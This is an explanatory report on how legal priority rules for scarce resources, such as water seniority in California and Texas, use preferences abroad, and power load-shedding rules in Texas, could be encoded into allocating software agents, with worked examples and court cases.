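# Encoding legal priority rules into autonomous agents that allocate scarce public resources

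## What does an allocating agent do in a shortage, and what is a legal priority rule?

An allocating agent is a computer program that decides, or proposes for a person's approval, how much of a scarce resource each user receives. The resource may be river water in a drought, electricity when power stations cannot meet demand, or radio frequencies that two neighbours cannot use at the same time. The people who run such a program are seldom free to choose who goes short, because statutes, court decrees and regulations set an order in advance. A priority rule is a rule that puts one class of user or right ahead of another. A curtailment is an order or action that reduces or stops a user's supply.

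Much of the experience with this kind of software comes from California. *Drought water right curtailment analysis for California's Eel River* (Lord, Magnuson-Skeels and colleagues, 2018) reports that over about a century the state granted water rights to more than five times its mean annual runoff. As a result, many people with valid rights cannot use them in a dry year.

### One decision from start to finish

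In 2026, the Scott River in far northern California went through a whole cycle of curtailment within a few weeks. The State Water Resources Control Board, which administers the state's water rights, set out the events in its *Order Imposing Water Right Curtailment and Reporting Requirements* (2026). Officials made the decisions, and an allocating agent in their place would have to do the same work: estimate the supply, collect the demands, look up the rights, compute the cuts, issue the orders and measure compliance.

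On the Scott, the supply estimate rests mainly on one gauge near Fort Jones. To protect salmon and related fish, a regulation sets a minimum flow there of 150 cubic feet per second in May, 125 for the first 23 days of June, and 30 in August. Diverters can share only the water above that minimum. The flow fell below it on the evening of 20 May. Officials could also expect no snowmelt to raise the river later, because the May snow survey had found snowpack at one percent of the historical average. The State Water Board's *SWRCB Water Supply Demand Assessment* (2024) describes how the Board estimated supply on the Russian River, further south, by running hydrologic models on observed and forecast climate data.

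Demand figures come largely from the users themselves. California's right holders must report their water use each year, but the reports vary so much in quality that planners struggle to use them for a whole watershed, according to the State Water Board's *Drought Tools and Methods*. For the Russian River, the Board ran scripts that found and corrected unit-conversion errors, duplicate reports and diversion points plotted in the wrong place. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, so if someone recorded a senior user's gallons as acre-feet, a program that applied the law perfectly would cut off everyone with lower priority to meet a demand that did not exist.

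The agent then has to match each user to a right and each right to a class. The Scott River regulation sorts rights into nine priority groups and cuts them in order, from Group 1 (rights acquired after a 1980 court decree) to Group 9 (certain groundwater rights). Lord and colleagues number their users in the opposite direction, with user 1 having the highest priority. A program that confused the two conventions would cut the wrong people first, and its arithmetic would still look correct. Records can also have gaps. The Board issued its order of 5 June 2026 because reporting errors, administrative errors and changes in rights had kept some users off the original July 2024 curtailment order, although their rights belonged to curtailed groups.

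To compute the cuts on the Scott, an agent would compare the gauge with a set of thresholds. On 21 May the Board reinstated curtailments for Groups 1 to 8, which include all the known surface water rights in the watershed. The river rose again within two days. On 25 May the Board conditionally suspended the cut for Group 8, and on 27 May it replaced the general ban with a schedule for all eight groups. Under the June version of that schedule, Groups 1 to 6 may divert after giving notice if the flow is rising and above 175 cubic feet per second. Between 125 and 175, they need the Board's approval for a specific amount. Group 7 only has to give notice and check the gauge every twelve hours, Group 8 needs neither notice nor approval, and everyone must stop as the flow approaches 125. Other watersheds require more calculation. For the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, the State Water Board's *Water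 Unavailability Methodology for the Delta Watershed, 2021-2023* compared supply with demand to find the priority at which water ran out.

A calculation has no legal force until an official with the authority to do so turns it into an order. The deputy director of the Board's Division of Water Rights signed the Scott River order, and anyone who received it had 30 days to petition for reconsideration. In an emergency regulation for the Delta watershed, the State Water Board (2022) authorized the same official to issue curtailment orders by priority, but required the Delta Watermaster's agreement before any order went to users in the area known as the Legal Delta.

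Compliance is the hardest part to observe. At 12:30 on 3 June the Fort Jones gauge read 124, one unit under the minimum, and the Board emailed users to remind them that all surface diversions should have stopped. The gauge measures the whole river, so a low reading does not show who is still pumping. The Board therefore requires each user to certify how they responded to the order, and it relies on the public to report unauthorised diversions. Violators risk fines of up to $10,000 a day, plus $3,000 for each acre-foot they take. The flow that remains after everyone has responded becomes the next estimate of supply, and the process repeats. The State Water Board's *Russian River Drought Response* archives fifteen successive lists of who could and could not divert between June 2022 and March 2023.

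### The rules that set the order

Seniority ranks rights by date, so the holder of the oldest right takes a full share before the next oldest takes anything. Western water lawyers call this "first in time, first in right". In practice it often produces a cut-off date. Maven's Notebook's *NOTICE* (2024) reproduces an official announcement for the Shasta River, near the Scott, that required everyone with a right dated after 1 January 1958 to stop diverting at once.

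Use preference ranks rights by their purpose. A law may put domestic supply ahead of industry, and industry ahead of irrigation, regardless of the rights' dates.

Under pro rata sharing, all the users covered lose the same proportion of an entitlement or baseline, and none has priority over another. California applies it to riparian rights, which belong to the owners of land along a stream, and Lord and colleagues measure each owner's share against that owner's normal use. A percentage cut can also replace curtailment. The farming newspaper WLJ reports that groundwater users could avoid curtailment by reducing their use by 30 percent on the Scott or 15 percent on the Shasta.

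A floor is a minimum quantity that a user keeps whatever the rest of the order provides. On the Scott, people whose only water source is a curtailed diversion may still take water for drinking, cooking and washing. They can self-certify up to 55 gallons per person per day but must petition for more. The minimum flow for fish works like a floor for the river.

An exemption removes a use from the cut. The Scott River order exempts diversions that neither consume water nor change when it reaches others, such as a small hydropower plant that returns its water to the same stream. The Board calls both floors and exemptions "exceptions", but a program has to treat them differently, reserving the quantity a floor sets and checking whether a use meets the condition for an exemption.

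### Sixty units and three users

Suppose a river can supply 60 units of water, but its users want 100. A town's homes want 40 units and hold a right dated 1990. A factory wants 30 and holds a right dated 1950. A farm wants 30 and holds a right dated 1910.

| Rule | Homes | Factory | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use preference: homes, then factory, then farm | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Seniority | 0 | 30 | 30 |
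| Pro rata sharing | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Floor of 10 for homes, then seniority | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Under use preference, the homes get their 40 units, the factory gets the other 20, and the farm gets nothing. Under seniority, the farm and the factory take all the water because their rights are older, and the homes get nothing. Under pro rata sharing, everyone gets 60 percent of what they asked for. Under the floor rule, the homes get 10 units first, then the farm takes 30 of the remaining 50 and the factory gets the last 20.

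Each result follows exactly from a type of rule that legislatures and courts could adopt. A programmer therefore cannot implement an instruction to "follow the law" until somebody specifies the rule. An instruction to avoid waste or to deliver as much water as possible would not settle the choice either, because all four allocations deliver the full 60 units.

If the factory were upstream and returned every unit it took, the agent could exempt it from the count. Under seniority, the farm would then receive 30 units and the homes the other 30, while the factory operated as before.

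The results also depend on users reporting their needs honestly. If the farm claimed to need 60 units, pro rata sharing would raise its allocation from 18 to about 28 and reduce both neighbours' shares. Seniority would give it the entire river. An agent has to check each request against the size of the user's right and the record of past use before it applies any rule.

A clerk can work out the allocation for three users by hand, but for hundreds of users on a branching river, engineers often write the problem as a linear program, in which the aim is to choose quantities that minimize or maximize a weighted sum, within limits on other weighted sums of those quantities. "Linear" means that the quantities are never multiplied by one another, so doubling a shortage doubles its contribution to the sum. Standard software called a solver finds the best quantities.

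In the example the quantities are *h* for the homes, *f* for the factory and *a* for the farm. The limits are that *h* + *f* + *a* cannot exceed 60, and that nobody receives less than zero or more than they want. To express seniority, the programmer attaches a penalty weight, a cost per unit of shortage, to each user: 3 for the farm, 2 for the factory and 1 for the homes. The solver then looks for the smallest value of

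3 × (30 − *a*) + 2 × (30 − *f*) + 1 × (40 − *h*).

The seniority allocation leaves the homes 40 units short, for a total penalty of 40. The penalty would be 76 under pro rata sharing and 110 under the use-preference allocation, so the solver returns the seniority allocation. If the programmer gives the homes a weight of 3 and the farm a weight of 1, the same program produces 40, 20 and 0. A floor is one more limit, *h* ≥ 10. Pro rata sharing needs a requirement that every user receive the same fraction of the baseline. The program therefore encodes the legal rule in a few numbers and limits, which a lawyer can inspect but a programmer can also get wrong.

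### Four kinds of agent

Allocating agents differ in where they store the priority rule, which affects how easily people can check it. They also differ in how much they are allowed to do without human involvement.

A fixed rule engine encodes the rule as explicit conditions that determine which user to cut and when. The clearest example is the spectrum access system, which already acts on its own. These systems manage a band of radio frequencies in the United States that the Navy and other federal users share with commercial networks. Under the eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), a system that is notified of a federal signal must confirm within 300 seconds that it has suspended the interfering commercial devices or moved them to another frequency, which leaves too little time for an official to review each cut.

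An optimisation program encodes the priority rule as weights and limits, as in the three-user example. Lord and colleagues designed one such program, the Drought Water Rights Allocation Tool (DWRAT). It computed allocations for the Russian River to advise officials, who issued the curtailments.

Developers of a learned controller don't write the priority rule as an instruction. They let the program try actions, usually in a simulator, and adjust it to earn a higher score. Any tendency to follow seniority comes from the design of the score and the cases used in training. Developers tested *MARLIN* (2025), a prototype reservoir controller, over a simulated year on river systems in the western United States. Other AI models only provide advice. Virginia Tech researchers built one to help policymakers manage competition for water between farms and semiconductor plants, according to Water Online's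 *As National Drought Deepens, A New AI Model Helps Balance Water Demands* (2026).

A language-model agent works from text, such as a statute, a weather report or an operator's request. It can plan a series of steps and call other software to carry them out. The priority rule may appear only as a passage in its instructions. *WaterCopilot* (2026) is a virtual assistant that advises managers in the Limpopo River Basin in southern Africa. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that runs pumps and valves in a simulator. *Grid-Mind* (2026) presents a prototype that assesses requests to connect to the power grid, and describes language-model agents for power operations as being at an early stage of development.

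Designers often combine these kinds. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, recommend that a language model interpret the request and choose the tools, a trusted solver do the arithmetic, and the result be checked separately before it reaches the operator. In one of their tests, on electric vehicle charging, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as an agent that passed the calculation to a solver.

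Electric utilities use AI mostly for tasks peripheral to the allocation decision. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they use it to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that outputs they cannot audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could retrace which data an AI system had used, which steps it had taken and why. Such a utility would struggle to defend a power cut if a customer asked which rule it had applied.

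## What does water law say about who is served first in a drought?

Who is served first in a drought depends on which decision an official is making. The water law of a single state usually contains several orders of priority. One may govern who receives a new permit, another who must stop pumping when the river falls, and another how a supplier divides a short supply among its customers. These orders can contradict one another without any fault in the law, because they apply to different decisions. A program that applies a genuine legal ranking to the wrong decision will produce an unlawful allocation. The agency that administers rivers in Texas misapplied a ranking in this way in 2012.

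### Land, dates and uses

Riparian rights belong to the owners of land along a stream. The doctrine came to America from English common law and took hold mainly in the wetter eastern states. Riparian owners rank equally regardless of when they began using water, and an owner who has never used any may start. Each may make reasonable use of the stream, so in a shortage they all cut back. However, common law puts household use and drinking water for domestic animals ahead of commercial irrigation and manufacturing.

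Prior appropriation separates water rights from land ownership. People acquire a right by taking water and putting it to a beneficial use, and the date on which they began or applied fixes its seniority. Each right has a stated quantity, which is only an upper limit. Under the Texas Legislature's *Water Code*, a right covers no more than the holder can put to beneficial use, and a holder who wilfully abandons the use for three successive years forfeits it. An agent that read only the volume on the permit could reserve water for a right that had shrunk or been forfeited.

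Legislatures later added lists that rank uses of water, nearly always with domestic supply first. The legal effect of these lists varies. Some govern only new permits. If a town and a mine apply for the same unclaimed water, the town gets it, but once both hold permits, the permit dates decide who goes short. Other lists reorder existing rights during a drought, so a town with a right from 1990 draws water before a farm with a right from 1910. Elsewhere, a preference only allows a city to take the farm's water through a legal process that compensates the farmer. Until the city has completed that process and paid, the farm is still served first.

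The wording of a list of preferred uses rarely shows what the list is for. A programmer has to find the separate provision that gives the list legal effect, and that provision can change. For example, the Wagstaff Act, a Texas statute of 1931, made later appropriations for farming or industry subject to the right of any city to appropriate the water for domestic use without paying. The Texas code no longer contains that rule.

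### The orders in the Texas Water Code

One chapter of the Texas code contains most of these rules. River water belongs to the state, and people acquire rights to it by appropriation. The chapter recognises no riparian right in land that left state ownership after 1 July 1895, but it does not affect older vested rights. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues the permits and administers the rights. Groundwater follows separate rules. Rutherford's *Rescuing Agricultural Water Rights* explains that landowners own the water beneath their land and may pump it for any non-wasteful purpose, subject to local district rules.

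Section 11.024 ranks the uses of state water. Domestic and municipal uses come first, and the section calls appropriation for them superior to appropriation for every other purpose. Agriculture and industry share second place, followed in order by mining, hydroelectric power, navigation, recreation and all other beneficial uses. Under Section 11.123, which Counsel Stack's *Permit Preferences* reproduces, the commission must prefer applications in that order and must also prefer those that make the fullest use of the water. The list therefore ranks applicants for water rights, although Section 11.024 read alone could seem to require cutting off farms to keep homes supplied.

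Section 11.027 governs people who already hold rights, and it is one sentence long: "As between appropriators, the first in time is the first in right." It does not mention what anyone uses the water for.

Section 11.039 governs how a supplier divides water among its customers, such as the towns that buy from one reservoir owner. If the supply is not covered by a water conservation plan that meets state rules, subsection (a) requires the supplier to divide the available water in proportion to each customer's entitlement, so that "preference is given to no one and everyone suffers alike". If such a plan covers the supply, subsection (b) lets the supplier divide the water in proportion to either each customer's entitlement or that entitlement minus the water the customer would have saved by following the plan.

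The choice matters when, for example, a supplier has 60 units for two towns entitled to 60 and 40, and the larger town failed to save 20 units because it ignored the plan.

| | Larger town | Smaller town |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | 60 | 40 |
| Entitlement less the savings it missed | 40 | 40 |
| Share of 60 units on the first baseline | 36 | 24 |
| Share of 60 units on the second baseline | 30 | 30 |

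Both results are pro rata and lawful, so a program can't carry out the instruction "share pro rata" until the supplier has picked a baseline. Under subsection (c), neither formula prevents the supplier from serving someone who has a prior vested right to the water, so seniority can still affect who is served.

Section 11.033 calls the right to recover water from other uses for essential domestic supply "paramount and unquestioned", the strongest language in the chapter. The same section gives cities and other public bodies the power of eminent domain, which lets them take private property for public purposes. A city must still go through a legal proceeding and compensate the owner to take the water.

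Suppose a farm has a right from 1910 and a city has one from 1990. If the river can supply only one of them, section 11.027 gives the water to the farm. If the city supplies neighbouring towns under contract, section 11.039 sets how the city must spread the loss among them. Section 11.033 allows the city to take the farm's right and pay for it. Section 11.024 affects the outcome only if somebody applies for a new permit.

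Water for rivers and bays is less protected under this arrangement. Texas permits can require their holders to leave water in the stream, but section 11.0235 allows those conditions to be temporarily suspended when an emergency requires the water elsewhere. KRIS TV's *TCEQ approves emergency order to pause reservoir water releases* reports a similar suspension, in which TCEQ let Corpus Christi keep water that a 2001 agreement would have sent to Nueces Bay. Whether a minimum flow can be suspended may vary by state.

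### Dow's call on the Brazos

Dow Chemical runs a large plant at Freeport, where the Brazos River reaches the Gulf of Mexico. It is by far the biggest user on the river and needs about 100,000 gallons of fresh water a minute, according to Texas Public Radio's *In Major Water Case, Win for Ranchers is Loss For Cities*. In mid-2009 the river fell to 50 cubic feet per second, less than half of what Dow's smallest pump needed. Dow made a priority call, a senior holder's request that the state stop junior holders from taking water. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality had never received a priority call and took weeks to respond. It then cut off about 46 billion gallons of junior use, mostly by farmers and ranchers, but no additional water reached Dow's pumps.

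Two years later the legislature wrote a procedure for such orders. Subsection (a) of the new section 11.053 allows TCEQ's executive director to suspend or adjust rights in a drought "in accordance with the priority of water rights established by Section 11.027", which ranks rights by date. Subsection (b) requires the order to make the most of beneficial use, keep the impact on right holders small, prevent waste, take account of conservation efforts and leave lawfully stored water in its reservoirs. The order must also follow section 11.024's ranking of uses "to the greatest extent practicable".

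In 2012, TCEQ adopted rules to carry out the section. One clause, reprinted in TCEQ's *Suspension or Adjustment of Water Rights During Drought or Emergency Water Shortage*, let the director spare a junior right because of concerns about public health, safety and welfare. The director could then require the holder to show within 14 days that it had looked for other water, and could cut the right if the holder had not made a reasonable effort.

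Dow called again on 14 November 2012, and TCEQ had to work out how senior the company was. Dow held one certificate with four priority dates: 20,000 acre-feet from 1929, 150,000 from 1942, 65,000 from 1960 and 3,136 from 1976. Under a state rule, a holder uses the water with the oldest priority date first. Dow had already taken 84,898 acre-feet, which exhausted the 1929 portion, so its call had a priority date of 14 February 1942. Dow's seniority therefore dropped in steps as it used more water during the year. An agent that stored a single priority date for each user would have ranked Dow incorrectly for part of the year.

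TCEQ's *Order suspending water rights on the Brazos River* (2012) reports that flow near Rosharon had averaged 264 cubic feet per second in the latest week, against a drought threshold of 1,610. Dow needed 225 cubic feet per second and had 41 days of water in storage. The order imposed a 180-day suspension on upstream rights dated after February 1942, except those for municipal use, power generation and certain domestic uses. The exemption depended on how the water was used, not who owned the right, so the order suspended some rights held by the cities of Clifton and Lampasas. In all, TCEQ suspended 845 rights, 716 of them for irrigation, according to Texas A&M AgriLife's *Court of Appeals Sides with Farmers in Surface Water Case*.

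In the earlier example, such an exemption would take water from both the farm and the factory. Seniority split the river's 60 units equally between the farm, which had the oldest right, and the factory, and left the homes with nothing. If an official exempts the homes and then applies the dates to everybody else, the homes get 40, the farm gets 20 and the factory gets nothing. The farm is then 10 units short, while the homes, the newest user, receive all they asked for. This is a priority inversion, in which a lower-priority user receives supply that could have gone to a higher-priority user who is still short.

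### Why the courts rejected the exemption

The Texas Farm Bureau, a farmers' organisation, and several individual right holders sued in December 2012. They accepted that TCEQ could answer Dow's call by suspending junior rights, but objected to its choosing which junior right holders to spare. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Texas Supreme Court Rules on Surface Water Rights* reports that they also argued the order amounted to a taking of property that deserved compensation. Dow thought TCEQ should have cut off more users.

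The trial judge held TCEQ's drought rules invalid on 6 June 2013 because they departed from the priority system. TCEQ appealed, and in April 2015 the Thirteenth Court of Appeals in Corpus Christi upheld the judgment in *Texas Commission on Environmental Quality v. Texas Farm Bureau*.

TCEQ mainly argued that section 11.053 was ambiguous, so the court should accept the agency's interpretation. Subsection (a) requires action in accordance with seniority, while subsection (b) requires the director to ensure conformity with the preferences among uses, and TCEQ said these commands conflicted. Texas courts defer to an agency in this way only when a statute is ambiguous. Rutherford recounts that the court found no ambiguity and held that the legislature meant the priority system "to take precedence in any type of suspension or adjustment". The factors in subsection (b) still bind the director, but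 only in choosing among orders that follow the priority dates.

Earlier drafts support this reading. A 2011 House amendment in the Texas Legislature attached the seniority requirement only to suspensions and gave the director a separate power to adjust diversions "to address an imminent hazard to public health". A Senate amendment attached the requirement to both powers and left out the health clause. The enacted section does the same, although the House amendment had already shown how a health exemption could be written.

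TCEQ also relied on its general authority to protect the public. The court said nothing TCEQ cited gave it a general power to suspend rights after issuing them, and that its authority "must not exceed its express legislative mandate". The judges also pointed to section 11.139, which TCEQ had not used. That section sets out a separate procedure for urgent threats to health and safety, and it requires compensation for the people who lose water.

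The Texas Supreme Court asked for full briefs and then, on 19 February 2016, declined to hear the case. That left the ruling in place but does not establish that the justices agreed with its reasoning. There is little dispute about what the decision means. Rutherford writes as an advocate for farmers, and TCEQ lost the case, yet TCEQ's *Authority to Protect Public Health, Safety, and Welfare During Droughts* (2021) gives the same account of the holding: the agency may not exempt a junior right from a priority call, even to protect public health.

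A program that put domestic use first would have repeated TCEQ's error on every river in the state. The mistake would have been hard to catch because the ranking appears in the Water Code, specialists had turned it into formal rules, and the program would have passed any test against those rules. Only a check against the statute and the courts' interpretation of it could have exposed the error. A program that sorted rights by date and ignored subsection (b) would also fail, because it could cut off junior holders for no benefit. A senior holder in Texas has no right to a futile call, one in which stopping the juniors would not bring usable water to the senior.

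### How a junior city can still get water

Dow called again on 26 June 2013, less than three weeks after the trial court's judgment. This time TCEQ also suspended or adjusted many municipal and power rights. TCEQ's *Order suspending and adjusting water rights in the Brazos River Basin* (2013) records what each holder told the agency about its needs. Marlin had another source, Graford had not used its junior water for 12 years, and two power companies had idle generating units. Reservoir owners had to explain how they would let incoming water pass downstream to Dow. Suspended users could take water again whenever the river rose past set levels at seven gauges, because Dow could not have used all the water at those times.

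That order came close to satisfying both rankings, but only because the cities it cut had other water or did not currently need the junior right. Satisfying both would be harder if a city had a junior right and no alternative. TCEQ responded to 32 priority calls between 2009 and 2018. By September 2021, no call since the ruling had required it to cut off a junior city or power plant, but it warned that a future call might.

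Such a city could lawfully buy water from a supplier, apply for an emergency permit if the river had unappropriated water, or ask TCEQ for an emergency transfer of someone else's water right. If it received a transfer, it would have to pay the fair market value of the water and compensate for any damage the transfer caused. Only retail and wholesale water suppliers qualify for this health-and-safety transfer, so a power station could not use it. An allocating agent could identify these options and estimate their cost, but it could not treat the transfer as complete just because the city needed the water.

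TCEQ considers these remedies inadequate because some places have neither unappropriated water nor a practical alternative supply. It has proposed that the legislature give it power to protect those places. Rutherford argues that cities mostly want cheap water, and that a city that knew it was exempt would have no reason to buy a senior right. He adds that a city can spread the cost of buying one over its customers, whereas a farmer would bear the whole loss alone. His argument is strongest for a city that has had years to plan, and weaker for a town that is about to run dry when no seller can physically deliver water to it.

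The legislature has not settled the matter, and Section 11.053 shows no amendment since 2011. TCEQ proposed repealing its invalid drought rules in October 2022 and later did so. A member of the public pointed out that these had been the only rules under the section, which requires TCEQ to adopt rules. The repealed rules had never applied in the parts of the state that have a watermaster, an official who supervises diversions day by day. The lower Brazos has had one since 2014. A developer would therefore find a clear order of priority in the statute but little current regulation on how to apply it.

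### California's mixed order

California recognises riparian and appropriative rights on the same rivers. Riparian owners generally come first and share a shortage among themselves, and appropriators follow, earliest first. Appropriators who began before the state's permit system took effect in December 1914 needed no permit, and they rank ahead of everyone who has applied since. However, an appropriation made while the land along the stream was still public can outrank the riparian right of whoever later acquired that land.

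A program therefore cannot rank Californian water rights by date alone. It must share water proportionally among riparian right holders, follow strict date order among appropriators, and record the exceptions. Green Nylen, Owen and Harder (2023) note in *Managing Water Scarcity* that curtailment usually follows priority, but that other legal requirements and policies affect how much water is available in the first place. Right holders have also disputed in court how far the State Water Board may go in curtailing the oldest rights.

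Section 106 of the California Water Code ranks domestic use as the highest use of water and irrigation as the next highest. Like the Texas list, this ranking most clearly affects permits. Under section 1254, the Board must follow the same ranking when it acts on applications, and under section 1460, a municipality's application for domestic water is first in right even if it was not first in time. Section 106 does not require the Board to serve a city with a recent right before a farm with an old one whenever the river runs low.

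Section 106.3, which the legislature passed in 2012, declares that every human being has a right to safe, clean, affordable and accessible water for drinking, cooking and sanitation. State agencies must consider that policy when they adopt or revise relevant regulations and policies. The section does not require the state to supply the water or to pay for new infrastructure. It also sets no quantity, so a program could not turn it into a limit without a further rule, such as the Scott River's allowance of 55 gallons per person per day.

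California thus protects a minimum amount of water for domestic use, while the rest of a city's demand keeps its usual priority. In the three-user example, the allocation that supplies a domestic minimum and then follows seniority is much closer to California's approach than the one that meets all domestic demand first. Drinking water has a strong claim to the protected minimum, but water for lawns does not, even though both are domestic uses.

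### Laws that rank uses or reserve a basic supply

Spain grants water through concessions, which are time-limited rights to use public water. Article 60 of its Water Act tells the authorities to follow the order of preference in each river basin's plan when they grant concessions. If a plan has no order, the Act supplies one:

1. town supply, including industries in the town that use little water and draw on the municipal network
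2. irrigation and other farming
3. electricity generation
4. other industry
5. aquaculture
6. recreation
7. navigation
8. all other uses.

A basin plan may rearrange the lower places but must keep town supply at the top.

Article 60 ranks uses to set the order in which concessions are granted, and it makes each concession liable to compulsory purchase for the benefit of a higher-ranking use. Both mechanisms have counterparts in Texas. The ranking does not govern temporary cuts in a drought, which come under other articles. Article 55 allows a basin authority to limit use for a time, but users who benefit at others' expense must compensate them. Article 58 lets the government take exceptional measures by decree in an extraordinary drought. Someone who built an allocating agent from article 60 alone could therefore repeat the Texas mistake under Spanish law.

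The Act favours towns in other ways too. The consolidated text from Spain's official gazette, BOE (2001), allows the authorities to waive competition between applicants when the water is for a town, and it makes giving towns the best-quality water in an area an aim of water protection. The Act also requires people who share one intake or concession to form a users' community, whose elected board arranges how the water is distributed while respecting acquired rights and local custom. An agent working for such a community would need its ordinances as well as the national priority list.

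South Africa sets water aside before it considers anyone's entitlement. The National Water Act of 1998 creates a Reserve of the water that people need for a basic supply and the water that aquatic ecosystems need. Officials must give effect to the Reserve when they exercise their powers under the Act, and licence holders share what remains. Regulations under a companion statute define a basic supply as at least 25 litres per person per day, or 6,000 litres per household per month, which are figures a program can use.

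The Act is less definite about that remainder. When a catchment agency restricts use in a shortage, Schedule 3 requires it to give preference to the Reserve and to treat users fairly and reasonably. The agency must also consider how severe the shortage is, how it will affect users and how strategically important each use is. An agent could protect the Reserve by calculation, but the Act gives no formula for what is fair between a power station and an orchard, so a person with authority would have to decide that or adopt a rule for deciding it.

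New South Wales, in Australia, does reorder existing rights by use. Under section 58 of its Water Management Act 2000, licences for town utilities and for domestic and stock water rank above all others, and high-security river licences rank next. "Supplementary" licences, which generally let holders take surplus flows, come last. If the state has to reduce allocations, it must reduce those of a higher category at a lower rate than those of a lower one. Cutting towns by 10 percent and ordinary irrigators by 40 percent would fit that rule, whereas under Texan seniority the junior holder would lose all its water before the senior holder lost any. Section 58 does not set how far apart the rates must be, so a programmer would have to find that in the river's water-sharing plan.

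The Act also changes its order as a drought worsens. Its ordinary water-sharing principles put protecting the river and its ecosystems first and basic landholder rights, such as household and stock water, second. In a severe shortage, the Minister can suspend a river's sharing plan, and section 60 then sets a different order. Household needs and essential town services come first, and the environment comes second. The third group includes watering livestock, high-security licences and power generation, and the remaining licences come fourth. An agent in New South Wales would have to check whether the Minister had suspended the plan before deciding whether to put the river or the town first.

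## What do power and spectrum rules say about who is cut first?

Power rules rarely rank every customer. In Texas, they protect a list of critical users, and utilities spread the cuts among everyone else. Spectrum rules for the 3.5 GHz band rank users in three tiers, and software enforces the ranking without waiting for an official. Both systems have to act much faster than water regulators. TCEQ took weeks to respond to Dow's first priority call, whereas Texas grid operators once had nine minutes to avert a possible blackout of the whole grid.

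### Customers and feeders

Generation on a power grid has to match demand at every moment. If demand is higher, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal level, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. If the frequency stays too low, generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage and can black out the whole grid. To prevent this, operators deliberately disconnect some customers, which is called load shedding.

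When there is time, people order the cuts. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, first calls on customers who have agreed to reduce their use in an emergency. If that is not enough, it tells each local utility to cut demand by a pro rata share of the remaining shortage, and the utility chooses which circuits to open. Utilities try to rotate the outages among neighbourhoods.

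Under-frequency load shedding covers emergencies that develop too fast for people. Utilities fit some circuits with relays, which measure the frequency and typically disconnect the circuit within half a second of its reaching a set level. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by the US energy regulator and the organisation that sets grid reliability standards, gives the levels that applied in Texas:

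| Frequency | Minimum share of load that relays cut | Time before generators may disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| 59.4 Hz | none | 9 minutes |
| 59.3 Hz | 5 percent | 9 minutes |
| 58.9 Hz | 15 percent | 9 minutes |
| 58.5 Hz | 25 percent | 9 minutes |
| 58.4 Hz | 25 percent | 30 seconds |
| 58.0 Hz | 25 percent | 2 seconds |
| 57.5 Hz | 25 percent | no delay |

A relay responds only to frequency, regardless of who is on the circuit, so engineers have to apply any legal priority in advance, when they choose which circuits get relays.

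Texas rules define critical loads as those that public safety depends on, such as hospitals, police and fire stations, important water plants and homes with life-sustaining medical equipment. The rules sort these customers into four classes, one for public safety, one for industry and two for residents with serious medical conditions. Public safety and industrial customers must notify their utility to get the designation.

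The rules protect individual customers, but a utility usually cuts power by opening a feeder, a line that carries electricity from a substation to a district. Everyone on that feeder loses power. Suppose a utility has three feeders that each carry 10 megawatts (MW). The first serves a hospital using 2 MW and homes using 8 MW. The second serves a water plant using 1 MW and homes using 9 MW. The third serves only homes. ERCOT orders the utility to cut 15 MW.

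Unprotected customers use 27 of the 30 MW, but the utility can cut only 10 MW, the third feeder, without disconnecting a protected customer. To reach 15 MW, it also has to open one of the other feeders. If it chooses the second, it cuts 20 MW in total, 5 more than ERCOT asked for, and the water plant loses power while the homes near the hospital keep theirs. Changing the ranking would not remove this priority inversion. The utility would have to install switches closer to individual customers or give the water plant its own line.

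Britain's plan for a long shortage, the Electricity Supply Emergency Code, also combines rotation with a protected list. Network companies assign premises to lettered load blocks and disconnect the blocks in turn, normally for three hours at a time, with more blocks off in each period as the shortage deepens. Operators of essential sites can apply in advance for protection, which depends partly on whether the network can supply the site while its neighbours are disconnected. Most customers therefore have equal priority and share the hours without power.

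### The Texas outages of February 2021

Early on 15 February 2021, during a severe winter storm, Texas power stations failed faster than ERCOT could reduce demand. ERCOT ordered utilities to cut 1,000 MW at 1:20 a.m. and another 1,000 MW soon afterwards, but the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz and stayed there for more than four minutes. Relays cut about 276 MW of load during the drop. If the frequency had stayed that low for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation could have disconnected, which might have taken down the entire grid.

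The frequency recovered, but the shortage kept cuts in place for nearly three days, with a peak of 20,000 MW that evening. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. FERC and NERC report that at least 210 people died during the storm, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

Rotation broke down because too few circuits were available. On 15 and 16 February, ERCOT's orders amounted to between 14 and 28 percent of load. Utilities also had to keep 25 percent in reserve for the automatic relays and keep critical circuits on. If critical circuits carried, say, 30 percent of load, then 45 percent was left to share the outages. Dividing the size of the cut by the size of that group gives the share of time each customer spends without power:

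- a cut of 14 percent leaves them without power 31 percent of the time
- a cut of 28 percent leaves them without power 62 percent of the time
- a cut of 28 percent, with critical circuits at 45 percent of load, leaves them without power 93 percent of the time.

In the last case, outages barely rotate, so the same people go without power throughout. Each feeder that a utility protects lengthens the outages for customers on the others.

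Some Texas utilities ran so short of circuits to cut that they manually disconnected ones they had reserved for relays, which cut power automatically when the grid's frequency drops too low. Those circuits could not then have helped if the frequency had dropped again. FERC and NERC recommend doing this only as a last resort, starting with the circuits whose relays trip at the lowest frequency, because those are the least likely to be needed.

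The critical lists were also incomplete. Gas-fired power stations depend on wells, processing plants and pipelines, and much of that equipment runs on electricity from the grid. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not protected from manual cuts. When utilities shed load to save the grid, they also cut power to some of the sites that supplied fuel to the stations still running.

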